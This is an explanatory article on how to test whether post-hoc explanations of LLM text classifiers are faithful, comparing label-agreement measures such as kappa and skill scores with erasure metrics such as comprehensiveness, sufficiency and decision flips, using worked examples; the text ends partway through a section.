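# Testing whether an explanation of an LLM text classifier is faithful: label agreement and reasoning fidelity

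## What does it mean for an explanation of an LLM classifier to be faithful?

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative reviews, or several dozen kinds of request to a bank. For years, people usually built one by training a model on thousands of hand-labelled examples. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can classify text without that training set, because the user can list the classes in a written instruction and ask for one of them. But the LLM computes the label from billions of learned numbers and gives no reason with it, so someone who wants to know why it flagged a message usually has to use a second method that produces an explanation afterwards.

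Such an explanation is *post-hoc*, meaning that it is produced after the decision, by a method separate from the computation that made the decision. The LLM under study is the *target model*, and any method that produces post-hoc explanations of it is an *explainer*. An explainer can produce a wrong explanation, which may look just like a right one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the target model's decision.

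### From a prompt to a label

An LLM generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To classify a hotel review, a prompt gives the review, lists the permitted labels and stops where the answer should begin. The probabilities of the label tokens at that point are the classifier's output. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark of about 92,000 decisions of this kind, set out the calculation for open models. If z(k) is the log-probability of the token for option k, the probability of that option is

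p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

where K is the number of options. Suppose the review reads "The room was spotless, but breakfast was cold", and the next token is "positive" with probability 0.72 and "negative" with probability 0.18. The remaining 0.10 lies on tokens that are not labels. Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.80 for positive and 0.20 for negative. The label with the highest probability is the predicted label, and that probability, here 0.80, is the model's *confidence*, as *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) defines the two terms.

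With two labels, the same information can also be expressed as *log-odds*, the difference between the two log-probabilities. Here the log-odds are log 0.72 − log 0.18 = 1.39, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−1.39)) converts them back to 0.80. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds its two-way LLM classifiers in this form. Log-odds show differences more clearly when confidence is close to 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than a hundredth to the confidence but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. LLM classifiers often produce scores this high. For the two models whose token probabilities it could read, *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that between 65% and 94% of the raw scores were above 0.99.

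Real label sets are more complicated than this example. A label can have several spellings, and *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) adds up their probabilities. Labels can also be several tokens long. "Very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first token can't distinguish them. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) therefore scores either the whole label or only the positions where the labels differ. Replacing each label with a single letter avoids the problem, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average for the models in that paper. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the label probabilities depend on that reasoning as well as on the review.

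Many tests of explanations record how far a model's confidence falls when the text changes, so they depend on how that confidence is measured. Anyone can read token probabilities from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, but the companies behind closed models often withhold them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini stopped doing so at version 3.1 Pro. Some newer services return a probability for every label directly. Where no probabilities are available, a tester can ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, though this may not be an equivalent measurement. Cook and Song measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. Token-based scoring reached 0.74 to 0.77, against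 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. Hsiao, however, found stated confidence the better signal when recent GPT models judged text quality.

### Attribution methods and surrogate models

Most explainers for text classifiers fall into two families. One family produces *attributions*, which give each word or sentence a score for how much it contributed to the predicted label. These scores are often displayed as a heat map over the text. Four attribution methods recur in this literature, and *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses all four for comparison.

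- **Occlusion** removes or masks one piece of the text at a time and records how far the output for the predicted label falls. If the confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.55 without "spotless", that word scores 0.25.
- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature an importance value for one particular prediction. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory: a word's score is the average change it makes to the output as words join the text one by one, over all possible orders (in practice, an approximation to that average).
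- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a baseline input with no content, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. The steps take place in the numerical representation of the words inside the model, so the method needs access to the model's internals.
- **DeepLIFT** also uses a baseline, but compares the network's activity on the baseline with its activity on the real text. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers, giving each unit a share according to how far its own activity moved.

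A *surrogate model* is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the target model and used as an explanation of it. Its training labels are the target model's predictions, including the wrong ones. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, distinguishes global surrogates, such as a decision tree that reconstructs the target's overall logic, from local ones, which cover only inputs close to a given one. LIME is the best-known local surrogate method. It makes many copies of a text with random words removed, collects the target model's output on each, and fits a weighted sum of word presences to those outputs, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. Each word's weight in the sum also serves as its attribution score, so surrogate models and attribution methods overlap.

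### Convincing, correct and faithful

Under the standard definition, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Much of the paper's argument distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other.

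*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok" to illustrate explanations that LLMs write about themselves. Suppose a classifier labels this sentence "negative" and an explainer highlights "boring". Nearly everyone would accept that explanation. But if the model had learned to answer "negative" whenever a short review contains "but", then "boring" would be a good reason for the label without being the reason the model returned it, and inspecting the heat map would not reveal the error.

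Jacovi and Goldberg describe an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would learn to distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. An explanation's usefulness to people is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Confusing the two does the most harm when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) makes a similar point about court documents, where an unfaithful explanation can hide biased or arbitrary grounds by making the decision look principled.

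A plausible explanation can also be faithful. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) measured the two properties separately on BERT and RoBERTa, small, older language models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. As a stand-in for human judgement, they had GPT-4 pick out the important words, given only the text and the label. They then replaced the top-ranked words and measured the effect on the classifier's confidence. A higher score means that the confidence depended more on the chosen words. On a set of newsgroup posts, GPT-4's choices scored 0.58 with BERT, compared with 0.22 for Integrated Gradients, which had full access to the network, and 0.89 for Shapley values. An informed guess about which words should matter can therefore be close to the words that do, at least in tasks where a few words reveal the class, but its faithfulness still has to be measured.

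People also mistake accuracy on the task for faithfulness. Suppose the target model is given "I have never had a bad night here" and labels it "negative" because of the word "bad". The label is wrong, but wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, arguably more. An explanation that cites "bad" is faithful. One that describes how "never" reverses the meaning is unfaithful, because it describes a better classifier than the one in use. Accuracy can also mislead when measured over a whole dataset. If the target model is right on 80 of 100 reviews and a surrogate is right on 95, the surrogate may look like the stronger system, but it must disagree with the target on at least 15 reviews, and on those it explains decisions that the target didn't make. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct labels in tests of faithfulness.

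An LLM classifier's confidence is not a reliable measure of its accuracy. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* notes that among predictions with confidence above 0.9, substantially fewer than 90% may be correct. An explanation of a confident prediction explains why the model was confident, whether or not that confidence was justified.

### A matter of degree

An explanation short enough to read approximates a much larger computation. It loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They observed that much of the literature treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and looked for counterexamples, which they thought unproductive because the search will nearly always succeed.

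Jacovi and Goldberg instead want a graded standard that would let a researcher call a method faithful enough for some purpose. The grade could vary across models and tasks. For example, a method might work well for the sentiment of film reviews and badly for question answering. The grade could also vary across inputs, so that a researcher could trust an explainer on one kind of text, or even on a single decision, without trusting it everywhere. The argument about lost information seems sound, but it shows only that errors exist, not how large they are. How much error is tolerable depends on the use, and Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal criteria as an open challenge to the field.

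### Why every test is indirect

Even a graded standard needs something to compare an explanation with, and nobody has the true list of reasons for a model's decision. An open-weight model makes every number in its computation available, but those numbers are not reasons that can be compared directly with a heat map. Words that people mark as important show what would have persuaded people, which may not be what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if humans understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues also describe this lack of a ground truth. They note that a heat map can look wrong because the explainer or the model is at fault, and that a sensible-looking map can come from a flawed explanation of a flawed model.

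Researchers therefore ask what should follow if an explanation were faithful, and check whether it does. A failed check counts against the explanation, but a passed check is weaker evidence because something other than faithfulness might have produced the same result. For text classifiers, researchers rely mainly on two such consequences.

*Label agreement* is the share of texts on which the explainer predicts the same label as the target model. If a surrogate has captured the target's reasoning process, it should predict the same labels. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to an assumption they find in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One direction is nearly trivial, since the same process on the same input gives the same output. The other direction, that matching predictions imply matching reasoning, is a much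 stronger claim, and a high score proves faithfulness only if it holds. The test also requires an explainer that produces labels, as a surrogate does. A heat map can be tested this way only if someone adds a rule for turning its scores into a label or asks people to guess the model's decision from the map.

*Reasoning fidelity* is how well an explanation identifies the parts of the input on which the target model's decision depended. If "spotless" drove the positive label, removing it should weaken that label, and removing words with low scores should change little. Erasure metrics measure this by deleting or keeping text in the order that the explanation gives. This approach also assumes that some parts of a text matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. In "not bad", for example, each word's contribution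 depends on the other.

Papers use "fidelity" to mean different things. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for the degree to which an explanation model mimics the target's decisions, which is label agreement. Wei and colleagues also check how accurately their surrogate predicts the LLM's classifications, but they reserve "fidelity" for the LLM's underlying reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" as the heading for both, with 34 references for tests of whether a surrogate reproduces the target's output and 75 for tests that perturb the input according to the explanation. Readers therefore need the formula behind a claim of "high fidelity" to know which meaning applies. From here on, *label agreement* refers to matching labels and *reasoning fidelity* to finding the parts of the input that mattered.

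### How much "reasoning" these tests can reach

The term "reasoning fidelity" also implies more than the tests measure. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them, and they find no standard answer. Most tests check only which input words would have changed the output if they had been different, which falls short of describing the model's internal computation.

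Two imaginary classifiers show the gap between label agreement and reasoning fidelity. One counts words of praise, subtracts words of complaint and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. The other looks up each review in a table that lists every possible review with the label the counting program would have given. Deleting any word from a review has the same effect on both classifiers' answers, so the same attribution scores equally well on both, even though only one of them counts words. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to examine how they work internally, which methods for evaluating explanations seldom do. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the group of metrics for a surrogate's "internal faithfulness" has three references.

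For many purposes, input dependence is the right thing to know. An applicant who wants to find out whether a foreign-sounding name changed the outcome doesn't need to know how the network's layers processed it. But the input includes more than the text being classified: it also contains the instruction, the list of labels and the way the prompt codes them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* kept a statement fixed and swapped only which of the letters A and B stood for "true". The probability of the same answer from Google's Gemma 2 9B model changed by 4 percentage points on average. An attribution restricted to the words of a review cannot show an influence like that, so it can rank every one of those words correctly and still leave out something the decision depended on.

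## How often does the explainer predict the same label as the LLM?

The most direct test of a surrogate model is to run it on texts that the target model has already classified and count the matching labels. If f(x) is the target model's label for text x and g(x) is the surrogate's, then over N texts

label agreement = (number of texts where g(x) = f(x)) / N

Wei and colleagues call this share "accuracy" and report an average of about 90% for their own surrogate. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) calls it "surrogate fidelity". The test texts have to be new to the surrogate, because a surrogate that had memorised its training texts would match the target's labels on them without having learned any general pattern.

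The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so the surrogate's score drops whenever it correctly labels a text that the LLM mislabels. Munoz and colleagues measure performance on the task separately, as the difference between the two models' accuracies divided by the average of those accuracies. A small difference in accuracy doesn't imply high agreement. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the LLM and the surrogate each label 90 of 100 reviews correctly. Their accuracies are equal, but they agree on all 100 reviews if they mislabel the same ten, and on only 80 if none of their mistakes overlap.

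### Origins in rule extraction

The measure comes from research in the 1990s on extracting readable rules from neural networks. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem. A trained network can label any input, so an algorithm can use it to get as many labelled examples as it needs. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied the idea to decision trees with an algorithm called TREPAN. For each point where the tree could branch, TREPAN estimates the share of inputs that reach it and multiplies this by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. It expands the point with the largest product first, because that is where agreement can increase most.

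Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way, and they reported it beside accuracy. Fidelity was also one of four criteria in a 1995 framework by Andrews and colleagues, which *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* counts among the most influential proposals of the period.

TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples across four datasets. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the published agreement and accuracy figures determine how many errors the two models share. On congressional voting records, the network was wrong on 7.8% of examples, and the tree must have repeated about five-sixths of those errors. On DNA sequences that might contain a promoter (a stretch where the copying of a gene begins), the network was wrong on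 9.4%, and the tree repeated only about two-fifths of those errors. The trees were nearly as accurate as their networks, trailing by 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points respectively, but the promoter tree is a much worse account of why its network made mistakes.

### Matching the model and doing its job

A surrogate can also match its target closely but be poor at the task itself. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained small neural networks to predict numbers rather than classes, then fitted a linear surrogate to each network's outputs. Eshbaugh scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

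The surrogate matched the network's predictions of medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. Its linear form can't account for all of that gap, because an ordinary linear model trained on the actual costs reached 0.78. The surrogate learned from the network's outputs, including their errors, and could add to those errors where it differed from the network.

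Eshbaugh's second example uses Californian house prices. The network and its surrogate learned from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both. It predicted house prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range, but slightly better in the richest tenth, where the network was much less accurate than before.

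Both results limit what a reader can infer from a high agreement score, though neither shows that these surrogates are poor copies. A network may outperform a simpler model because of the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses.

### When one label dominates

High agreement is easy to reach when the target model gives most texts the same label. Suppose an LLM labels 900 of 1,000 reviews "positive" and 100 "negative". A surrogate that labels every review "positive" agrees with the LLM on 90% of them but explains nothing. A more discriminating surrogate that matches 850 of the positives and 70 of the negatives agrees on 92%.

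*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic for comparing two raters, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own mix of labels but assigned them independently of the other. The discriminating surrogate predicts "positive" 880 times, for the 850 matched positives and the 30 negatives it misses. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.59. For the surrogate that always predicts "positive", chance agreement is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

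| | Always "positive" | Discriminating surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the LLM's 900 positives | 100% | 94% |
| Agreement on the LLM's 100 negatives | 0% | 70% |
| Overall label agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The first two rows show agreement for each class separately, which is more informative than either summary. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) reports such a pair of rates, with the target model's output in place of the true labels. It also helps to measure agreement among only the texts that the surrogate gives a particular label. The discriminating surrogate labels 120 texts "negative", and the LLM agrees on 70 of them, or 58%. Anyone who takes the surrogate's rule for "negative" to be the LLM's rule will therefore be wrong about the LLM's label for about four in ten of the texts the rule selects.

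Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If the surrogate kept its rates of 94% and 70% on a set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, its overall agreement would fall to 82% and its kappa would rise to 0.64. Neither overall agreement nor kappa is comparable across datasets with different mixes, but the per-class rates can be compared more safely.

Small test sets add sampling error. For an agreement rate p measured on N randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), so a rate of 90% on 200 texts has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. The estimate for the rarer class is less precise, because 200 texts with the same mix would include only about 20 negatives. A rate of 70% on 20 texts has a margin of about 20 points.

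When two surrogates are tested on the same texts, the difference in their agreement with the LLM depends only on the texts where exactly one of them matches the LLM's label. In the example there are 120 such texts. The discriminating surrogate matches the LLM on 70 of them and the constant one on the other 50. The discriminating surrogate therefore leads by 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is just over 2 points, so overall agreement on 1,000 texts would not be enough to tell a useful surrogate from a useless one.

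### Agreement on probabilities

Label agreement also ignores the LLM's confidence. If the LLM gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, the labels match despite the large gap. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly equal but produce different labels. When the LLM's probabilities are available, a tester can compare them directly with the surrogate's.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared difference. With f(x) and g(x) now standing for the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give to the positive label,

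D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

The first pair above contributes 0.2304 to this average and the second contributes 0.0004, which reverses the verdict of label agreement.

Burger connects the formula to the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the LLM's probability is 0.80, the surrogate's is 0.60, and "positive" is correct 80% of the time. The surrogate's expected score is 0.8 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.20. The LLM's is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and the difference of 0.04 equals (0.60 − 0.80)². The same equality holds for any pair of probabilities under this assumption that the LLM's probability matches the true frequency.

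Squared disagreement is therefore the surrogate's *regret*, the extra loss from forecasting with the surrogate instead of the target if the target's probabilities were correct. They don't have to be correct, because the assumption only makes the target the standard of comparison, just as label agreement uses the target's labels as the standard.

On its own, a squared disagreement of 0.05 is hard to judge, so Burger divides it by the disagreement of a simple reference predictor r:

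Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

The reference might return the same probability for every input. A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the target, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the reference is closer to the target. Skill is roughly the equivalent of kappa for probabilities instead of labels. If the reference always returns the target's average output on the test inputs, skill equals Eshbaugh's R².

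Agreement can also be measured in log-odds. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) had an LLM write surrogates for 32 clinical models that it could only query. The surrogates' log-odds matched the models' with a mean R² of 0.976 and an average gap of 0.126. A gap of that size is about 3 percentage points near a probability of 0.5 and about a tenth of a point near 0.99. The surrogates fit closely but were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms each, compared with 42 in an analyst's version, which had an R² of 0.959.

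Correlation between two models' log-odds can overstate their agreement, much as a dominant label can inflate label agreement. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-odds of eleven LLMs on yes-or-no reading questions, treating one LLM as a possible surrogate for another. The median r² (squared correlation) over pairs of models was 0.718, but it dropped to 0.498 among questions whose true answer was yes and to 0.407 among those whose true answer was no. Models that mostly answer correctly have high log-odds on the yes questions and low log-odds on the no questions. This separation alone produces a strong correlation, so much of the apparent agreement about confidence was agreement about the answer.

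Another weakness of a squared correlation is that it ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. A surrogate whose log-odds were always 5 lower than the target's would have an r² of 1 but give the opposite label on many texts. Burger's skill score and the R² used in the clinical study penalise such a shift.

### Agreement around a single text

So far the test set has been a sample of the kind of text the target model classifies, which suits a global surrogate. To test a local surrogate such as LIME's, the tester has to decide which inputs count as near the one being explained.

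Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off among a surrogate's complexity, its agreement with the target and its *coverage*, the size of the region it describes. They fitted simple surrogates to a neural network inside circles of different sizes around one point. Agreement generally fell as the circle grew, and one feature's coefficient changed sign, so it counted for a class in one circle and against it in another. Almost any surrogate will agree with the network inside a small enough circle, but the explanation then applies to almost no inputs.

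The neighbourhood's width can greatly affect how closely LIME matches the target model. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the root mean squared error between LIME's predictions and the target's. For one wine classifier, the error was 0.009 at the narrowest setting and 0.652 at LIME's default width, which they consider too wide to be truly local. A report of high local agreement therefore means little unless it gives the width used.

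Even at a fixed width, average agreement can be high when agreement is poor at the point that matters most. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points and chose 50 locations where the network's probability lay between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 randomly scattered points and tested it on 4,500 others. Burger measured the surrogate's skill relative to always predicting the network's average probability on the fitting points.

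| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate disagreed with the network about twice as often near the explained input as it did overall. The overall figure mostly reflects the outer region, which contained more than three-quarters of the test points and where the surrogate did best. At the explained inputs, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average. Training it on the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference. Burger chose only inputs on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output is likely to change quickly, so the difference between local and overall disagreement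 may be smaller for inputs that a model classifies with confidence.

The method of generating neighbours also matters. In Burger's second experiment, adding random noise to five numerical columns of US census records produced impossible records about 73% of the time, mostly with negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between the columns did no better, while resampling from nearby real records produced no impossible ones. A surrogate fitted to the noisy records could agree well with its target on impossible records.

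In the third experiment, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogates to a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, at 250 census records, varying only how the neighbours were sampled. Shuffling columns independently, which breaks the links between features, changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of the explanations. Even a fresh sample drawn by the original procedure changed it in 8%. Squared disagreement on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. LIME's own sampler gave a different top feature in 90% of cases and raised disagreement to 0.0172, but it differs from the other procedures in several respects, so Burger does not attribute the change to any one of them. So surrogates that match the target about equally well can rank its features differently, even when the same method produced them.

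All of Burger's data are synthetic or tabular, with two classes and no text. The formulas apply unchanged to an LLM that returns probabilities for two labels, but the size of these effects on text is unknown.

### Why attribution maps pass automatically

An attribution map doesn't include a label, so a tester has to derive one from its scores. Adding up the scores is the obvious way, but several popular methods define the scores so that their sum reproduces the model's output on the explained text.

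SHAP has a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is a base value for an input with no words present, and the other terms are the scores of the M words. Integrated Gradients has a similar property called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines completeness to mean that the scores add up to the prediction minus the output for the baseline input. DeepLIFT's scores add up to the same difference.

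In the earlier hotel review, "The room was spotless, but breakfast was cold", the LLM gave "positive" a probability of 0.80. If the base value is 0.50, "spotless" scores +0.38, "cold" scores −0.10, and the remaining words add up to +0.02, the total is 0.80, so the map matches the LLM's label and probability. Swapping the scores of "spotless" and "room" leaves the total at 0.80, so the altered map agrees with the LLM just as well, although it credits the wrong word. Adding up the scores can reveal a calculation error, but it can't show whether the right words got the credit.

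In practice, the scores may not add up exactly to the model's output. Wei and colleagues estimated SHAP scores from 1,000 samples per text and approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. They then averaged the token scores within each sentence, and these averages no longer add up to the output. Occlusion scores are not guaranteed to add up to it either. If a review contains two words of praise and either would be enough for a positive label, removing one at a time may change very little, so both words score close to zero although together they account for the label.

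A method whose scores add up exactly can still divide the credit in many ways. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline and how the method defines an absent feature. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Wei and colleagues report label agreement only for their surrogate, not for SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion or DeepLIFT. To test those four, they had to change the text and observe what the LLM did.

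## How can deleting text show whether an explanation found what the LLM used?

If an explainer has found the text the LLM used, deleting the text it ranks highest should change the LLM's label or lower its confidence, while deleting low-ranked text should have little effect. An *erasure metric* measures how well the ranking meets this expectation. The tester deletes or keeps sentences in ranked order, runs the LLM on each shortened text, and records any change in its label or confidence.

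Wei and colleagues used six such metrics to compare their surrogate with four attribution methods. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) expresses all six in one notation. The metrics differ in which parts the tester removes, in what order, and what counts as an effect.

In the formulas below, f(x) is the probability of the label that the LLM chose for the full text x, whether or not that label is correct. If the LLM called a review "positive", f remains the probability of "positive" even after deletions that would make the LLM answer "negative". Removing a sentence means deleting it, as Zhou and Shah do, though some testers replace it with a placeholder. Many explainers work similarly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a family of them that delete, mask or replace words and measure the change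 in output. Occlusion belongs to this family, which is why two of the six metrics favour it.

### A review of four sentences

Suppose an LLM labels this review "positive" with a confidence of 0.90, the only other label being "negative":

1. The room was spotless.
2. The staff were friendly.
3. The station is a short walk away.
4. Breakfast was cold.

An explainer ranks the sentences in the order shown, from most important (s1, the room) to least important (s4, the breakfast). The tester removes sentences from the top of the ranking, then starts again with an empty review and adds them back in the same order. The LLM returns a probability even for an empty review, because the prompt still contains the instruction and the list of labels. The numbers are invented.

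| Number of sentences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence after removing that many from the top | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Confidence when keeping only that many from the top | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The tester also removes each sentence while leaving the other three in place. Confidence falls by 0.30 without s1, by 0.05 without s2 and by 0.10 without s3. It rises by 0.02 without s4, a complaint that counts against the label.

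### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in confidence when the tester removes the text ranked most important. Averaged over every step of the removal, for a text of L sentences, it is

comprehensiveness = (1/(L + 1)) × sum over l = 0, 1, …, L of [f(x) − f(x without its top l sentences)]

In the example, the falls are 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 1.75 / 5 = 0.35. Higher is better.

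*Sufficiency* is the fall in confidence when the tester keeps only the text ranked most important:

sufficiency = (1/(L + 1)) × sum over l = 0, 1, …, L of [f(x) − f(only the top l sentences of x)]

Here the falls are 0.40, 0.10, 0.02, −0.02 and 0, so their average is 0.50 / 5 = 0.10. A lower score is better, because the first few sentences of a good ranking restore the LLM's confidence. The name is slightly misleading, since a high sufficiency score means the top sentences were not sufficient.

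Both metrics come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Their basic versions use a single cut-off, so comprehensiveness is f(x) minus the confidence without the selected passage. An explainer that scores every word doesn't select a passage, so DeYoung and colleagues took as many of its top-scoring words as people had marked on average in that dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this gives no obvious cut-off where nobody has marked passages, and that scores with different cut-offs are not comparable across datasets. In the four-sentence review, comprehensiveness would be 0.30 with a cut-off after one sentence and 0.55 after three.

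Averaging over several cuts removes the need to choose one. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed this idea from tests of heat maps for image classifiers and used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Their formula also counts a step with no words removed, so it divides by six. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) divides the same five falls by five, so its average of 0.30 would be 0.25 under DeYoung and colleagues' formula. In a four-sentence review, most of those percentages come to less than one sentence, so it makes more sense to average over every sentence, as Wei and colleagues do.

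Their paper prints both formulas with an extra "1 −" in front, which would make a large fall in confidence lower an explanation's comprehensiveness score. The reported scores can't have come from that version, because some of the comprehensiveness scores are negative and 1 minus an average fall in probability is never negative.

A negative score under the usual formula means that the LLM became more confident, on average, as the supposedly important text was deleted. Both metrics lie between −1 and 1, but the LLM's confidence in its label for the full text narrows that range. For a four-sentence review labeled with a confidence of 0.90, both must fall between −0.08 and 0.72. If the confidence is only 0.55, comprehensiveness can't exceed 0.44, however good the explanation.

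The empty review also contributes the same amount under every ranking. In the example, it adds 0.40 / 5 = 0.08 to both scores, which is less than a quarter of the comprehensiveness score but four-fifths of the sufficiency score. Only 0.02 of the sufficiency score therefore depends on how the explainer ordered the sentences. The empty review's share of each score shrinks in longer texts. Scores can be compared with those of random orders, which DeYoung and colleagues report beside the scores of real explainers. On film reviews, random orders averaged 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, so a sufficiency score of 0.30 there would be barely better than that of a random order.

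The two metrics can give conflicting scores for the same sentence. Suppose a review reads, "Our last hotel was filthy. This one was the opposite." Deleting the second sentence leaves only a complaint, so the LLM's confidence in "positive" should fall sharply. But the second sentence means little on its own, so keeping only that sentence would not restore the confidence. An explainer that ranks it first will therefore score well on the removal step and badly on the keeping step. This difference is useful because it indicates that the label depended on the two sentences together.

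### Did the label change?

A large fall in confidence may not change the label, and a small one may. Two of the metrics record only label changes, called *decision flips*.

The *decision flip fraction* is the share of the text that the tester has to remove, from the top of the ranking, before the label changes:

decision flip fraction = (smallest l for which removing the top l sentences changes the label) / L

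In the example, the LLM still answers "positive" when its confidence in that label is 0.60, but switches to "negative" when it drops to 0.40, after two of the four sentences are deleted. The flip fraction is therefore 2/4 = 0.5. It ranges from 1/L to 1, and lower is better. With more than two labels, confidence in the original label can drop far below 0.5 without a flip, as long as no other label has higher confidence.

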